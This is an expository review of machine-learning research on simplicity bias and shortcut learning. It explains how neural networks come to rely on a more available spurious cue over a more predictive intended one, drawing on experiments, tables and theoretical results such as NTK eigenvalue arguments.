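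Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer fully connected network on 256 examples, each a string of 32 zeros and ones. The first half of each string contained the linear cue and the second half contained the XOR cue. The XOR cue had a predictivity of 0.9, while the predictivity of the linear cue ranged from 0.5 (chance) to 1. Before training, probes decoded the linear cue with about 75% accuracy and the XOR cue at chance.

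The experiment measured reliance on one cue by testing the network on data in which the other cue no longer predicted the label. When the linear cue's predictivity was 0.8, the network already relied on it more than on XOR, even though XOR would be right in about 69% of the cases where the two cues disagreed. The untrained network's ranking had correctly predicted which cue the network would rely on more, but such a ranking cannot show how much extra predictivity the other cue would need to reverse the result.

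After training, probes in this experiment could decode the linear cue fairly well even when its predictivity was 0.5 and it didn't help with the task. They could decode the XOR cue reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes trained on more data did little better. High decodability after training is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a cue.

### Strongly represented cues that are not doing the work

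In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition between cues by training networks to report several independent cues through separate outputs, usually until the networks were accurate on all of them. They then measured how much of the variation in the activations each cue explained. A cue can be perfectly decodable and still explain very little of this variation.

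In one experiment, a fully connected network was trained to output both the value of one input bit and whether the sum of four other bits was odd. It learned both perfectly, but the single bit explained far more of the variation in its internal activations. Training on the harder cue first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Lampinen and colleagues could reverse all the network's answers about one cue, without changing its answers about the other, by shifting the activations in the direction associated with that cue. This worked even for the weakly represented cue. The harder cue needed smaller shifts.

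Their image experiments show how this could mislead a forecast. Plain convolutional networks and ResNets both learned colour fastest and shape slowest, but the plain networks represented colour most strongly, while the ResNets represented shape most strongly. An evaluator who ranked cues by their strength in a trained ResNet would predict a preference for shape, while one who ranked them by learning speed would predict colour. ResNet20 followed colour on DSprites, which supports using learning speed, although the network and images were different. The order of cues in ResNets also changed when the images contained three objects and the researchers reduced each cue to two values.

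How strongly a network represents a cue is more informative about what a new classifier will do with the same activations, which matters when developers build on a pretrained model. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on top of the fully connected networks to predict a label that an easy and a hard cue predicted equally well. When both cues were highly predictive, the classifiers strongly favoured the easy one.

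Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that a spurious cue remained decodable even after the network had learned the intended cue well, when the two cues agreed in a large majority of examples.

### How hard each cue is to learn alone

An evaluator can also train a network on each cue separately and compare how long each cue takes to learn. This requires one training run per cue, but the results are available before anyone trains on the confounded data.

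In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) made small black-and-white images in three classes. One cue was a pattern of 27 pixels, which were spread evenly, gathered in the centre or gathered in a corner, depending on the class. The other was three symbols, also totalling 27 pixels. Each symbol was a plus sign or a cross, and the number of plus signs gave the class. Fully connected networks took an average of 95 epochs (passes through the training data) to learn the pattern alone and 849 to learn the symbols alone.

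When Wolnitza and Dellen trained a network on images with both a pattern and symbols as cues, it scored 96% on images with only the pattern and 33%, which is chance, on images with only the symbols. In a conflict test where 23% of the images had a pattern from the wrong class, the network got 76% right, about what it would score by always following the pattern. Both cues had the same number of pixels, so pixel count alone cannot explain the preference.

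A network may take much longer to finish learning a cue than to start using it. When Wolnitza and Dellen included the wrong patterns in the training data, the network scored 85% on the symbols alone, and training took only about 70 epochs. Comparing how quickly the network reaches moderate accuracy on each cue would probably be more useful than comparing how long it takes to finish learning each one.

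Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, measured a cue's difficulty by network depth instead of training time. At each layer, they classified an image using the labels of the training images with the most similar activations. An image's *prediction depth* is the earliest layer after which this classification no longer changes. They averaged prediction depth over a dataset to score the cue's difficulty.

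They then stacked two pictures in each image, with the spurious cue on top and the intended cue below, so that both always predicted the label. After training ResNet-18, they blanked out the top picture. High accuracy on the remaining half means the network learned the intended cue. The table gives the average prediction depth in brackets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Kuzushiji-MNIST has Japanese characters, Fashion-MNIST has clothing and CIFAR-10 has photographs.

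| Spurious cue | Intended cue | Accuracy with the spurious cue blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 98% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 69% |

The shallower cue won clearly in five pairs. In the remaining pair, results varied by 20 percentage points across four runs. This pair also had the smallest difference in depth, which suggests that the winning cue is harder to predict when the two are close in depth. The six pairs are not fully independent tests, because they all draw on the same four image datasets.

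### The first epochs

Other signals appear only once training on the confounded data has started. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, build on an earlier proof that a two-layer network at first behaves almost like a linear model. They represent each cue as a direction in the input with a length, ‖v‖. After t training steps, the cues' contributions to the output are approximately:

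Intended cue: A × t × ‖v_c‖² × n_c / n

Spurious cue: A × t × ‖v_s‖² × (n_same − n_other) / n

A is the same constant in both lines, n is the number of training examples, and n_c is the number in the class. The spurious cue appears in n_same examples of that class and n_other examples of the other class. In a fully confounded set, n_same equals n_c and n_other is zero, so only the lengths differ, and a spurious cue that is twice as long contributes four times as much.

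This supports Wolff and Wolff's emphasis on signal strength, and a second result supports their emphasis on noise. By the end of the nearly linear phase, the intended cue's contribution is at most about √2 × R_s / R_c, where R_s and R_c are the spurious and intended cues' noise divided by their respective lengths. A spurious cue with relatively little noise will therefore dominate. The theory does not cover cues that are not a single direction in the input, such as XOR.

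Yang and colleagues find spurious cues by grouping the examples in each class by the network's output. With coloured digits, the output depended almost entirely on colour up to the second epoch. They also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on nine broad groups of ImageNet categories. By epoch 8 the insect images had split into two clusters, and inspection showed that the network was using green leaves as a cue for insects. It misclassified many frogs as insects and still relied on leaves at the end of training.

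Nobody had labelled the leaves in advance, so clustering can reveal cues that are missing from an evaluator's list. But like the *UNMASK* screen, it cannot be used on a fully confounded training set.

Prediction depth does not have this limitation. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays, and after one epoch it was already classifying some images in its early layers. Heat maps showed that these layers responded to chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition. A peak in prediction depth at the early layers shows only that the network has learned an easy feature, so a person still has to judge whether the task should be that easy.

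These signals are clearest when one cue is much simpler than the other. Qiu and colleagues built datasets in which the cues were closer in complexity, and the networks learned both at the same time. On these datasets, Yang and colleagues' method found fewer than half of the conflicting examples, and fewer than half of the examples it labeled as conflicting actually were. Early training may therefore help least when the cues are similar in complexity, which is when a forecast would be most valuable.

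The cue a network learns first tends to remain dominant. Qiu and colleagues calculated that, once part of a two-layer network has learned the spurious cue, the training signal for the intended cue is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the share of examples in which the cues agree. This factor is 0.36 when λ is 0.9 and about 0.04 when λ is 0.99, and it approaches zero as the cues become fully confounded. The dominant cue can still change when the cues differ in predictivity. In one of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, the network first learned a linear cue with a predictivity of only 0.65 but later shifted towards the XOR cue.

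### When several cues score 100%

Probe accuracy cannot rank two cues that both score 100%. In Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, colour scored 100%, and it ranked first only because shape and texture scored lower. Giving the probes fewer examples might separate tied cues, but their order could then depend on how many examples the evaluator chose.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measure availability with a continuous score that could avoid this problem:

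A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖)

Here g lists the cue's value for every image, coded as −1 or +1. K is the *neural tangent kernel*, a table of how much a small training step on one image changes the output for another, and ‖K‖ is its overall size. Colour scores highly if a training step on one red object moves the output for other red objects in the same direction and for green objects in the opposite direction. The network can then learn colour quickly. Like a probe, this score requires labels for every candidate cue.

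When Lim and colleagues added a white patch to images of digits, the patch's score rose as they enlarged it from 1 to 49 pixels. They also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs of birds and faces, where labels based on the shortcut scored higher than the true labels. However, they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's answers on test images, so this experiment shows that the score agrees with a choice the network was already known to make. To test whether the score predicts the choice, researchers would have to fix the candidate cues and calculate their scores before training.

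## Linear cues against cues that need a complex boundary

Researchers who build their own cues can fix each cue's complexity before training. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) did this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They defined a cue's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as accurately as the cue allows. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one answer to the other.

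### Lines and slabs

When a cue is a single number, every piece of the boundary is a threshold. A *linear* cue needs one threshold, because one class has low values and the other has high values. In a *k-slab* cue, the classes alternate across k separate ranges, or slabs, so a classifier needs k − 1 thresholds. The default settings of Shah and colleagues give the following ranges.

| Cue | Values in one class | Values in the other class | Thresholds |
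|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1 to −0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| 3-slab | −0.27 to 0.27 | −1 to −0.47 and 0.47 to 1 | 2 |
| 5-slab | −1 to −0.76, −0.12 to 0.12 and 0.76 to 1 | −0.56 to −0.32 and 0.32 to 0.56 | 4 |

The gap between neighbouring ranges is 0.2 for every cue, so a slab cue is no harder to read than a linear one if the thresholds are known. A single threshold can classify at most 75% of examples correctly from the 3-slab cue, by separating one outer slab from the other two.

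A typical training example in these experiments contains 50 such numbers, one linear cue and 49 slab cues, each of which predicts the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues then rotate the data, so each number the network receives is a mixture of all 50 cues and the network must learn which directions are useful.

They also made an image version by stacking a handwritten digit from MNIST on a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs the digit zero with automobiles, and the other pairs the digit one with trucks. The digit is the linear cue, and the photograph takes the place of the slabs.

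### Randomising one cue at a time

To measure reliance on a cue, Shah and colleagues replace its value in each test example with the value from a randomly chosen example. The cue keeps its usual range of values but no longer predicts the label. A network that relies only on this cue drops to 50% accuracy, while one that ignores it stays as accurate as before.

This test differs from a conflict test because the cues still agree by chance in about half of the examples. It is easier to run when the cues occupy separate parts of the input, since the researchers only have to swap those parts between existing examples. If the cues were a square's shape and colour, they would have to redraw the square to change its colour.

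Accuracy can miss a weak dependence on a second cue, because the cue might change the network's scores without changing its answers. Shah and colleagues therefore also check the scores and their AUC, which measures how well the scores separate the classes. AUC is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for random scores.

When the data contained one linear cue and many 5-slab cues, randomising the linear cue reduced the AUC to about 0.5, while randomising all the slab cues at once left it at 1.0 and barely changed the scores. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. They also relied on a single 5-slab cue when the others were 7-slab cues, so networks rely on the simplest cue available even when it isn't linear. A network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simple cue when there were 249 complex ones. Networks trained without the simple cue reached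 100% accuracy from the slab cues, so those cues were not too hard to learn.

Four standard image networks, including ResNet50, used only the digit in the stacked images. Randomising the digit reduced their AUC to between 0.50 and 0.52, and randomising the photograph had no effect. The result also held for two other pairings of digits and photographs. GoogLeNet, one of the four, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone, so the photograph was also a good cue, though not quite as good as the digit.

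A network that ignores the photograph is just as confident when the photograph contradicts the digit as when the two agree, so evaluators cannot find these conflicts by looking for inputs on which the network is unsure.

### When the simpler cue is also less accurate

Shah and colleagues then made the linear cue less predictive than the others. In 10% of examples, they drew its value at random from the gap between the classes, which limits its accuracy to 95%. The other 49 cues were 7-slabs that still allowed 100% accuracy.

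They trained six fully connected networks on 40,000 examples, trying 180 combinations of training settings for each and keeping the combination that did best on held-out data. Test accuracy was still only 94% to 95%, and randomising the linear cue reduced it to 50%. Training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, higher than the linear cue alone can achieve. Since the networks did not use the slabs, they must have memorised most of the training examples that the linear cue misclassifies.

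Changing the optimiser, the type of hidden unit or the size of the initial weights did not help in the experiments with equally predictive cues. Starting from a network that already used the slabs helped somewhat. After further training on data with a linear cue, it still used the slabs but also began to use the linear cue. Training from a point halfway between this network and a random one again produced a network that relied only on the linear cue.

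An *ensemble*, which combines the answers of several separately trained networks, helps only if its members make different mistakes. When the data contained a linear cue that allowed 75% accuracy and 7-slab cues that allowed 100%, ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every member used the linear cue. When all the cues were 5-slabs, different networks adopted different cues, and ensembles improved accuracy. In that case, the number of pieces doesn't help predict which cue a network adopts, because all the cues have the same number.

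*Adversarial training* adds small, deliberately harmful changes to the training inputs so that the network learns to resist them. Shah and colleagues tried it on data with ten 5-slab cues with narrow gaps and ten 7-slab cues with gaps three times as wide. Using all 20 cues would have given the most resistance. The trained networks combined several 5-slab cues but ignored the 7-slab cues, and when the changes were too large to resist using the 5-slab cues alone, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%. This experiment helps to distinguish simplicity from signal strength, because the networks relied on the simpler cues even though the complex ones separated the classes more widely.

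Shah and colleagues draw the same conclusion for the stacked images, but the evidence is unclear. They report an accuracy of about 50% after randomising the photograph, which by their own test would mean the networks depended on it. But the figures for ordinary training in the same column are also about 50%, which contradicts the main experiment, so the column probably shows the effect of randomising the digit instead.

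### Why the linear weight grows and the slab weight does not

Shah and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and small random initial weights behaves this way (Theorem 1). With high probability, a short period of training makes the network almost perfectly accurate while it relies essentially only on the linear cue.

Each input in the theorem has d numbers. The first is the linear cue, which equals the label, −1 or +1. The second is a 3-slab cue with each slab reduced to a single point. It is 0 when the label is −1, and either −1 or +1, with equal probability, when the label is +1. The rest are random noise. The theorem also assumes that d is large, that the number of examples is at least of order d², and that training changes only the hidden layer's weights.

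Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. An example changes a unit's weights only if the unit's output is above zero for that example. The change to each weight is then proportional to the product of the label, the corresponding input and the unit's fixed output weight, v.

| Example | Share of data | Label × linear cue | Label × slab cue |
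|---|---|---|---|
| Label +1, slab cue at +1 | 25% | +1 | +1 |
| Label +1, slab cue at −1 | 25% | +1 | −1 |
| Label −1, slab cue at 0 | 50% | +1 | 0 |

Every example pushes the linear weight in the same direction. About half the examples activate a given unit, so each training step of size η changes the linear weight by about ηv/2. For the slab weight, the pushes from the first two rows cancel. The average change per step is:

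(ηv / 4) × [Φ((w₁ + w₂) / s) − Φ((w₁ − w₂) / s)]

Here w₁ is the unit's linear weight, w₂ is its slab weight, and s is the overall size of its noise weights. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of examples that activate the unit. If w₂ is zero, the two terms are equal and the slab weight does not change. If w₂ is slightly above zero, the unit is active a little more often when the slab cue is +1, which pushes the slab weight very slightly. The slab weight can therefore grow only from its tiny starting value, and by the end of the period the linear weight is larger than the slab weight by a factor of order √d or more.

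This explanation depends on symmetry more than on the number of pieces. The slab cue averages zero in both classes, so a small change to its weight does not help the network at first. A lopsided slab cue would have different averages in the two classes, so training would change its weight from the start, even though the cue would still need two thresholds.

In the theorem, all the hidden units end up with linear weights of the same size, so the network contains many copies of one cue. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that this kind of copying is a general cause of simplicity bias, because the last layer gives a cue more influence when more internal features repeat it.

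Theorem 1 covers only the period in which every example still contributes to the network's updates. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) prove in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* that simplicity bias becomes stronger later in training on data with an XOR-like pattern. They suggest that features learned midway through training may be more useful on new kinds of data, and their image experiments support this.

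### Is the preference really extreme?

Shah and colleagues call simplicity bias "extreme" because the networks did not use the complex cues at all. In most of their experiments, the simple cue determined every label, so a network that had learned it could predict the labels without learning anything else. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) used simple cues that only narrow down the possible labels.

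In Du's main training set, the digit 1 appears with automobiles and cats, and the digit 2 with dogs and trucks. The photograph determines which of the four labels is correct, and the digit rules out two of them. Du tested a ResNet-18 on every combination of digit and photograph, including those that never occurred in training.

The network first used the digit to narrow the choice to two labels, then used the photograph to choose between them. It classified 99.73% of test images with the digit 1 as automobiles or cats, whatever the photograph showed. When the digit was 1 and the photograph showed a dog, it classified the image as a cat 99% of the time. Only 49% of all its classifications were correct, but 97% correctly distinguished vehicles from animals, compared with 98% for a network trained on photographs alone.

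Du scores this behaviour by how consistently the network picks the same label for each kind of photograph from the labels the digit allows. The network scored 94%, where guessing scores 0% and perfect consistency scores 100%. Consistency is a better measure than accuracy here because the correct label is often not among those the digit allows. When Du reversed the roles, so that the digit determined the label and the photograph only narrowed it down, the score was 0.9% and the network used the digit to predict the label with 99% accuracy. This matches Shah and colleagues' result, and Du notes that the two papers do not conflict.

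The two papers also measure reliance differently. Shah and colleagues randomise one cue and measure accuracy. In Du's main dataset, randomising either the digit or the photograph would reduce accuracy to about 50%, so this test would show that both cues matter but not that the network applies the digit first. Establishing the order requires a table of the labels the network gives to each combination of digit and photograph.

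In another experiment, Du inverted the colours of the digits 0 to 4 in the training set, so that they appeared on a white background while 5 to 9 stayed on black. The digit's shape was enough to determine the label, but the network still used the background to decide whether a digit was in 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. On test images with the opposite background, it often mistook a 4 for a 9 and a 3 for a 5. A forecast for data like this should rank the cues and list the likely mistakes rather than pick a single cue.

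Networks do not always use the complex cue when the simple one leaves errors. In the ensemble experiment, the linear cue was wrong on 25% of labels, yet the networks ignored the slab cues, which predicted every label correctly. Those networks had few enough examples to memorise the exceptions. Plausibly, a network adopts the complex cue only when that is easier than memorising the examples the simple cue gets wrong, but none of these experiments tests this directly.

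Evidence from ordinary photographs also suggests that the preference for simpler features is a matter of degree. Lampinen and colleagues describe later work on ResNets trained on ImageNet, in which simpler features tended to appear earlier and have more effect on the network's decisions, though complex features also contributed.

### A proof for XOR

Hermann and Lampinen's network relied more on a linear cue than on a more predictive XOR cue. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove when a linear cue will dominate in a related setting. The XOR of two inputs always gives the correct label, and a third input, the spurious cue, agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of examples. The other inputs are noise. Their network has one hidden layer, and training changes both this layer and the output layer, unlike in Theorem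 1. Each training step uses new examples, so the network cannot memorise them.

They prove that, if λ is small enough, the network learns the linear cue first and exponentially fast. Their analysis covers about as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the linear cue. At the end of those steps, accuracy is close to 100% where the two cues agree and close to 0% where they disagree, so nearly every answer in a conflict test would follow the linear cue.

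In the early phase, the weights on the two cues change per step by approximately:

Linear cue: η × (current weight + θ)

XOR cue: at most η × (current weight + θ × (log d)^C / √d)

θ is the size of the initial weights and C is a constant. Both weights can grow like compound interest at a similar rate. The difference is in the second term, a fixed contribution at every step, which for large d is much smaller for XOR. The linear cue therefore gets a head start.

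The linear cue's head start later slows the learning of the XOR cue. Once the network gives confident correct answers on the examples where the cues agree, those examples change its weights very little. This suppresses the growth of the XOR weight exponentially. The linear weight also grows more slowly, but by then it already determines the answers.

The proof requires λ to be well below 1/log d, so conflicting examples must become rarer as the number of inputs grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated larger values of λ, the linear weights first grew and then shrank, and some hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps. The network could eventually classify both groups correctly, though the linear cue remained in a separate set of hidden units.

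For a simplified model with a single hidden unit, they calculate how fast the XOR weight grows once the linear weight has levelled off:

R = 2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ) / λ)

This gives 0.40 when 10% of examples are in conflict, 0.09 when 1% are and 0.014 when 0.1% are. Each tenfold reduction in conflicting examples makes XOR four to seven times slower to learn, and with no conflicting examples the rate is zero. The formula has not been proven for whole networks.

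The network learns the linear cue first, as the ranking by complexity predicts. According to the proof, how long that cue stays dominant depends on the share of examples in which the two cues conflict, which an evaluator can count if both cues are labelled. A conflict test early in training could therefore show complete reliance on a cue that would matter much less later.

### Complexity in small steps

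Comparing a linear cue with XOR gives only two levels of complexity. Paren used *parity* cues to get many levels. A parity cue is a string of bits, about half of which are relevant, and its value depends on whether the number of ones among the relevant bits is odd. XOR is the parity of two bits. Longer strings make the cue less available because the network has to learn which bits are relevant, and using only some of them doesn't help predict the cue's value.

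Paren compared a fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) with a small transformer. Given one noiseless cue and 10,000 training steps, the MLP reliably learned strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also learned 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples, but more data made it worse. With new examples at every step, it failed on strings longer than 10 bits, because the varied data slowed training so much that it could not fit even the training examples in time. Allowing more steps for larger datasets mostly removed this disadvantage.

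The transformer also did better than the MLP with cues that were often wrong, but worse with cues that were long. The two networks differed in size, learning rate and other settings too, so the results do not isolate the effect of architecture.

When Paren trained the networks on two cues, the results were much less extreme than those of Shah and colleagues. One cue had 8 bits and was right 85% of the time, while the other had 6 to 12 bits and a predictivity ranging from chance to 100%. With at least 80,000 training examples, both networks always learned to use the more predictive cue, even when it was longer. The transformer trained for more steps on larger datasets.

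A third experiment gave the networks one perfect cue and five short ones that were each right 60% of the time, so that a majority vote of the five would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the data almost perfectly but generally failed to use the perfect cue once it had 10 or more bits. When the weak cues had only 2 bits each, the networks could still use a perfect cue of 12 bits. This is surprising if the simplest distractions are the most harmful. The reason may be that shorter weak cues also add fewer irrelevant bits that the network can use to memorise examples.

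Parity cues therefore make a forecast more precise, but also dependent on more conditions. The forecast would have to specify the type of network, the number of examples and the number of training steps, as well as the length and predictivity of each cue.

### When nobody knows the boundary

Counting pieces works for slabs because the researchers chose where to put the slabs. Paren notes that the definition is hard to apply outside toy datasets. Even Shah and colleagues do not count the pieces needed to separate automobiles from trucks. They treat the photograph as the complex cue by analogy with the slabs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that researchers use such artificial images because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Their own definition is for networks with one hidden layer.

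The count also depends on how the input represents the cue. A 3-slab cue needs two thresholds, but one is enough if the network receives the cue's absolute value. For a shape cue in photographs, nobody knows how many pieces the boundary has in the space of raw pixels, and the number may be very different in the space of a trained network's activations. With text, one must also choose how to turn words into numbers, and there is no obvious axis along which to place thresholds for whether a reply is sycophantic.

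Without a count, a forecast needs another independent measure of a cue's simplicity. Du instead infers simplicity from the networks' behaviour, concluding that white patches are simpler than digits, and digits simpler than photographs, because the networks used them in that order. The prediction depths that Murali and colleagues calculated are an independent measure, and they give the same order for digits and photographs.

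## How availability trades off against predictivity

Complexity is only one reason why a cue may be hard to learn, and the easier of two cues is often the less predictive one. Forecasting which cue a network will use therefore requires knowing how much more available a spurious cue must be before the network uses it instead of a more predictive one. Hermann and colleagues studied this with artificial data in which they could set the predictivity and availability of two cues independently.

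### Building the data

They generate each example as follows:

1. Choose the label y, which is −1 or +1.
2. Draw two hidden numbers, z_s for the spurious cue and z_c for the intended cue. Each follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean yμ, so its sign usually matches the label. Within a class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.
3. Multiply each hidden number by its *amplification*, α_s or α_c, and place the result along a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions.
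4. In some experiments, pass a cue through several layers of a random network, which disguises it. The number of layers is the cue's *nesting*.
5. Add the two results. The network receives only the sum, a list of 100 numbers.

A cue's predictivity is Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so μ = 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9 and μ = 1.04 gives 0.85. Amplification, which represents making a cue larger or repeating it in more places, multiplies the cue by a positive number. This never changes the cue's sign, so its predictivity stays the same.

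The intended cue always has a predictivity of 0.9. The spurious cue is never more predictive or less amplified than the intended cue. Even when both have a predictivity of 0.9, the settings imply that the cues disagree on about 12% of training examples, so the training set is not fully confounded.

### Reliance beyond the best classifier

After training, Hermann and colleagues test the network on a grid of 30 values of z_s by 30 values of z_c and calculate:

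reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ × sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ × sign(z_c)| )

Here n is 900 and ŷ is the network's decision, coded as 0 or 1. If the network always follows the spurious cue, the first sum is 450 and the second is 0, so reliance is 1. If it always follows the intended cue, reliance is −1.

Some reliance on the spurious cue is justified because the cues are sometimes wrong on different examples, so a classifier that combines them can beat either one. With two cues of predictivity 0.9, the best classifier weights them equally and is right 92.4% of the time. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract what the statistics alone would recommend:

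shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

The optimal classifier comes from linear discriminant analysis, which gives the best possible boundary for two normally distributed classes with the same spread. This classifier's reliance can be calculated from the settings.

| Predictivity of the spurious cue | Reliance of the optimal classifier |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 |
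| 0.85 | −0.67 |
| 0.80 | −0.94 |

A network can have a positive shortcut bias without relying more on the spurious cue than on the other cue. At a predictivity of 0.85, a network that used both cues equally would have a reliance of 0 but a bias of 0.67. The bias shows whether availability matters at all, but an evaluator needs the reliance to forecast the result of a conflict test.

### What the networks relied on

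The standard network in these experiments was fully connected, with eight layers of 128 ReLU units (rectified linear units, which output zero when their summed input is negative). When the two cues were equally predictive, the network relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, it also relied too much on a less predictive spurious cue. Hermann and colleagues show the decision boundary of one such network, whose bias was 0.53. If its spurious cue had a predictivity of 0.85, its reliance would have been about −0.14, close to equal use of both cues.

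The other experiments varied one property at a time.

| Property varied | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Spurious cue amplified 64 times as much, predictivity 0.85 | Deeper networks had more bias |
| Type of unit | Spurious cue amplified 32 times as much, both predictivities 0.9 | Nonlinear units gave more bias than linear ones |
| Nesting of the intended cue | Equal amplification, spurious cue not nested | More nesting gave more bias |

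Networks with one hidden layer of linear units showed little bias across a range of amplifications and predictivities, but one layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias.

In the nesting experiment, the optimal classifier received the hidden numbers directly, while the network had to decode them from its input. A network that could not decode the intended cue at all would therefore also score as biased.

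To test amplification in images, Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square. The circle's colour was the spurious cue and the square's colour was the intended one, so the cues were of the same type and differed mainly in size. When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the bias towards the circle grew as its area increased from 400 to 2,000 pixels, in line with Wolff and Wolff's results on pixel count. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's.

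### Birds, backgrounds and faces

The same team then used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The team fixed the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 became more accurate on images where bird and background agreed and less accurate where they conflicted. Both changes were larger than for an optimal classifier. The team found a similar result with photographs of celebrities, where "attractive" was the intended label and smiling was the other cue.

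Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background is more available than the bird. This inference is circular on its own, but they avoided the problem in their next experiment by changing the background before training and checking whether reliance shifted in the expected direction. They enlarged the bird, removed squares of the background, turned it grey, filtered out its fine detail, or added one of two kinds of noise. Networks generally relied more on the bird as the background became smaller, noisier or less detailed.

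These changes have no common unit, so we can't tell from them how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of noise, or how much of either would offset a gain of 0.05 in predictivity. A larger bird also covers more of the background, so enlarging it changes two things at once.

How much predictivity a network gives up for availability also depends on its architecture. Paren gave networks five parity cues, each more predictive but less available than the one before. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached about 78% accuracy, far above the best fully connected network. With much more data, the fully connected networks did better, and no network came close to 100%.

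### Which patterns a network learns first

The neural tangent kernel, which measures how a small training step on one input changes the output for another, offers an explanation that starts from the training process. For two inputs x and x′, it is:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

∇f(x) gives the rate at which the output for x changes with each weight. In a very wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so we can calculate the whole course of training from the initial weights.

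Calculating the kernel for every pair of training examples gives a table, K. An *eigenvector* of K is a pattern of values across the examples that K multiplies by a single number, the *eigenvalue* λ, without otherwise changing it. An *eigenfunction* is the same thing defined for every possible input instead of a finite list. When the loss is the squared error, the remaining error along each pattern shrinks separately, as Lim and colleagues set out:

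error after time t = e^(−ηλt) × initial error

Here η is the learning rate. The network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first because each training step removes a larger fraction of their error.

Suppose a linear network receives colour as +2 or −2 and shape as +1 or −1, and trains on all four combinations of red or green with circle or square. The kernel for any two examples is the product of their colour values plus the product of their shape values. The colour pattern has an eigenvalue of 16 and the shape pattern an eigenvalue of 4, so doubling a cue's scale quadruples its eigenvalue. By the time the error along the colour pattern has fallen to 1% of its initial value, 32% of the error along the shape pattern remains.

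If the training set contains only red circles and green squares, colour and shape follow the same pattern across the examples, so K cannot be used to rank them. Training from zero weights gives colour twice the weight of shape, and since the colour input is also twice as large, colour contributes four times as much to the output. The network therefore classifies a new combination, such as a green circle, by its colour. This agrees with the formula of Yang and colleagues, in which a cue's early contribution grows with the square of its length.

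### Why scale matters more to a ReLU network

A linear network can undo amplification, because if a cue becomes ten times larger, a weight ten times smaller gives the same output. When the cues disagree often enough in training, only one set of weights fits best, and the function it produces does not depend on the scale of either cue. This probably explains the low bias of the linear networks in the experiments.

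For ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues derive a bias from the kernel, using several approximations. Their network has one hidden layer and is infinitely wide. They assume that each class is so tightly clustered that its average can stand in for all its examples. They also simplify the kernel, which for ReLU units is:

k(x, x′) = ‖x‖ × ‖x′‖ × h(u), where h(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π

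‖x‖ is the length of x, and u is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. The paper replaces h(u) with 0.265 × (1 + u)², which has a similar shape. At a right angle (u = 0), the replacement gives 0.27 and h gives 0.32.

They then ask how much the pattern of the learned function changes when one cue is rescaled. The linear kernel has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue. Rescaling a cue makes the function larger or smaller but cannot change its pattern, so the sensitivity to both cues is zero. The ReLU kernel has two eigenfunctions. One is the same as in the linear network, and the other gives the same value for an input and its exact opposite. Rescaling a cue changes the mixture of the two, and therefore the pattern. The difference in sensitivity between the cues has the same sign as:

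(α_s × μ_s)² − (α_c × μ_c)²

The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of amplification and μ. If the cues are equally predictive, this is always the more amplified one. The formula also gives the amount of amplification that offsets a given difference in predictivity, as shown below for an intended cue with a predictivity of 0.9.

| Predictivity of the spurious cue | Relative amplification at which sensitivities are equal |
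|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 1.5 |
| 0.70 | 2.4 |
| 0.60 | 5.1 |

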